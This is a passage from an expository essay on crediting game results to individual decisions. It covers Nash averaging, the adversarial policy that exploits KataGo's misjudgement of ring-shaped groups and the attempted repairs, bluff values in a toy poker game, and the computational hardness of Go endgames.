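Strength also depends on which other programs are in the comparison. If two more copies of the policy version joined the three programs above, the value version's strength would rise to +10 and the policy version's would fall to +6. The ranking would reverse even though every program plays as before. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore propose Nash averaging, which weights opponents by an equilibrium of a game in which each side chooses a player. Adding copies does not change the ratings it gives, and it rates all players in a three-way cycle equally.

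Weighting can determine whether a policy counts as superhuman. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to Atari results in 2018, human players tied with the best programs. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that the method can produce counterintuitive rankings.

The performance difference lemma still gives an exact sum for each opponent. But the value version usually loses to Zen, and its good decisions against the policy version do not explain those results. An average over both opponents does not accurately describe either match.

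### An edge over KataGo that only KataGo gives

Cycles can occur even when one of the players is superhuman. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. This is a counterexample to earlier work they cite, which argued that games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases. The adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo but only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against.

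The gap measured by a handicap also depends on the opponent's strategy. Shin Jin-seo won his match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert who had studied the adversary's games, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. That expert is presumably weaker than Shin in ordinary games, but KataGo misjudges the positions that the adversary's strategy produces. During its losses to the adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the large group.

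In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. By May 2023, a new network searching 32 positions per move won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired network when that network searched 4,096 positions per move.

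Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was the KataGo project's own, after another year of training. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods. The last column is for programs that searched 65,536 positions per move.

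| Repair | Games lost to earlier adversaries | Games lost to a newly trained one |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training on selected positions, to May 2024 | none against the original | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% against the original, with less search | 78% |

All three programs resisted the earlier adversaries well but not new ones, most of which used variations on the same ring-shaped groups. KataGo added support for transformers in 2026, but the third row suggests that switching to them may not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

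The share of KataGo's results that a decomposition assigns to ring-shaped groups depends on the opponent and on the version of KataGo. It is probably near zero against a professional playing normally, nearly all against the adversary, and different again after each repair to KataGo or retraining of the adversary.

### The worth of a bluff

In poker, the value of betting with one hand depends on how the player plays other hands. Suppose Ann and Ben have one round of betting left and the pot holds 100 chips. Ann is equally likely to have a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and only she knows which. She can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet 100 chips. If she bets, Ben can fold or call.

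If a share $q$ of Ann's bets are bluffs, Ben's average gain from calling is

$$200q-100(1-q)=300q-100$$

If Ben calls, he wins the pot and Ann's bet when she is bluffing and loses 100 when she isn't, so he should call if more than a third of her bets are bluffs. If Ann always bets her winning hands, she passes that threshold when she bluffs with more than half of her losing hands. In the table, Ben knows how often she bluffs and makes the best reply.

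| Share of losing hands that Ann bluffs with | Ben's best reply | Ann's result from a bluff | Ann's result from a winning hand | Ann's average over all hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | fold | – | +100 | 50 |
| a quarter | fold | +100 | +100 | 62.5 |
| half | either | −100 to +100 | +200 to +100 | 75 |
| three quarters | call | −100 | +200 | 62.5 |
| all | call | −100 | +200 | 50 |

A bluff with the same cards and the same bet gains 100 chips in one row and loses 100 in another. In the middle row, the value of a bluff depends on how often Ben calls, even when Ann's whole strategy is fixed. If he calls more often, her bluffs lose more and her winning hands gain more, and the average stays at 75.

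If Ben calls exactly half the time, a bluff averages zero, the same as checking a losing hand. Its advantage is therefore zero, and scoring actions one at a time would give bluffing no credit. But if Ann stopped bluffing and Ben noticed, her average would fall from 75 to 50, because he would stop calling when she bet her winning hands. Bluffing can also lower her average. If Ann checked all her winning hands and bet only with half of her losing ones, Ben would call every time and her average would be 25.

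The lemma's advantage of zero for bluffing is correct if Ben's strategy stays fixed. If he called half the time whatever Ann did, she would average 75 with or without bluffs. The zero is wrong only as a prediction of what happens when Ben adapts.

When Ann bets, Ben faces a single situation, although she could hold either of two hands. A player must follow the same policy in all the states that the player can't tell apart, as *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (2020) explains. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) defines the value of such a situation as an average over the hidden states, weighted by beliefs that depend on the other players' strategies. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) defines the value of a single action the same way, so even the value of one call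 depends on a complete strategy for every player.

The natural solution is to score a player's range, which is every hand the player could hold and its probability. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that the value of a subgame is then a list with one number for each private hand, and that calculating it requires the probability of each hand. If Ann plays her best strategy and Ben calls half the time, her list is 150 for the winning hand and 0 for the losing one. AIVAT already uses ranges when it averages over the hands a program could have held.

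An analyst can also score a whole strategy by its result against the opponent who does best against it. Ann's best strategy guarantees her 75 chips and never bluffing guarantees only 50, so never bluffing has an exploitability of 25. Those 25 chips measure the contribution of how Ann plays the last round as a whole, not of any one hand.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for large games. As Wang and colleagues note, an adversary's winnings give only a lower bound, because a better adversary might win by more. A score for a whole strategy also gives the player less guidance, because an exploitability of 25 could mean that Ann never bluffs or that she always does.

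### When the exact answer is too hard to compute

Go endgames with independent regions and no ko avoid the problems above, but exactly how much a mistake loses can still be too hard to compute. Wolfe (2002), in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*, proves that finding the winner is PSPACE-hard even when every region is small and safe stones separate it from the others. This puts the problem in the same class of difficulty as Morris's sums of abstract games.

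The proof starts from a game about a logical formula. Two players take turns making variables true or false, and one of them wins if the formula ends up true. Finding the winner of such games is known to be PSPACE-complete. Wolfe, building on earlier work by Yedwab and Moews, translates it into a Go endgame:

1. Each choice of true or false becomes a choice between two numbers. One player wins only if the chosen numbers add up to an exact target.
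2. Each pair of numbers becomes a pair of regions. When one player moves in one of them, the other has to move in its partner, and this decides which number counts towards the final score.
3. The regions have very different temperatures, so the players have to take the pairs in a fixed order. Whoever wins the logical game can then win the endgame too.

The constructions by Yedwab and Moews needed scores too large for a Go board of reasonable size, so Wolfe encodes the numbers in corridors instead. On the chilled board, each extra point of length halves the fraction of a point that a blocked corridor is worth, so a short corridor can represent a very small difference.

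Lichtenstein and Sipser had earlier proved, in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard*, that Go is PSPACE-hard for arbitrary positions on an n × n board. Robson later showed that Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete, so no method can solve every position in time polynomial in the board size. Wolfe adds that endgames with ko might be harder than PSPACE.

These results concern the worst case on larger and larger boards. They don't prevent a program from solving a particular endgame, as Müller's program did for the 29 areas of problem C.11. One of the two exact accounts of a Go endgame also remains easy to calculate if each region is small, because the change in a region's mean value can be worked out easily however many regions there are. The loss form with a perfect player becomes hard to calculate, because the points that a move loses depend on the best play across the whole board.

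### Existence, stability and measurement

In all these cases, the analyst lacks a single reliable number for each decision, but the reasons and what the analyst can still report differ from case to case.

In a failure of existence, the total has no unique split, even with one baseline, one opponent and perfect values. In the ko example, every division of the 5-point interaction gives contributions that sum to 9. The analyst can report the joint contribution of 9, or each decision's range over orders, which is 4 to 9 points for starting the ko and 0 to 5 for keeping the threat. With many decisions, a random sample of orders gives an approximate range. Unlike error bars, these ranges won't narrow with more games. Their ends also don't sum to the total, since the lower ends add up to 4 and the upper ends to 14.

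Stability fails when the split is exact for one baseline and opponent but changes with another. The remedy is to report results separately for each opponent. Suppose a program gains 6 points per game from fights against one opponent and loses 2 from fights against another. The average of +2 would wrongly suggest a small advantage against both. If readers need a single figure, the analyst should state the weight given to each opponent and check whether other reasonable weights would change the figure's sign. For a poker strategy, it makes sense to report separate results against a fixed opponent and an opponent who adapts.

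Measurement fails when a definite split exists but nobody can compute it, or the data are too noisy to estimate it. The analyst can often still find bounds. Hanner's theorem places the score of a sum of independent regions within one temperature of the sum of their means. Assuming each player in turn is komaster gives bounds on the mean of a hyperactive ko, and Müller and Gasser extended their endgame solver to compute bounds where the best play depends on ko. If the data are too noisy, the analyst can merge decision types until their joint contribution is larger than its error.

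An analyst can often tell which failure is present by changing one thing at a time. If the values are exact and a contribution still changes when the same decisions are swapped in a different order, the split is not unique. If the contribution changes with a new opponent, it is unstable. If it becomes stable with more games or a better evaluator, the problem was measurement. A single decision can have all three problems, as a ko threat does when the fight is too complicated to solve and the next opponent might ignore the threat. When value is measured in win probability instead of points, even independent endgames can lose their unique split, because a point gained in one region may matter only if the player also gains one in another.
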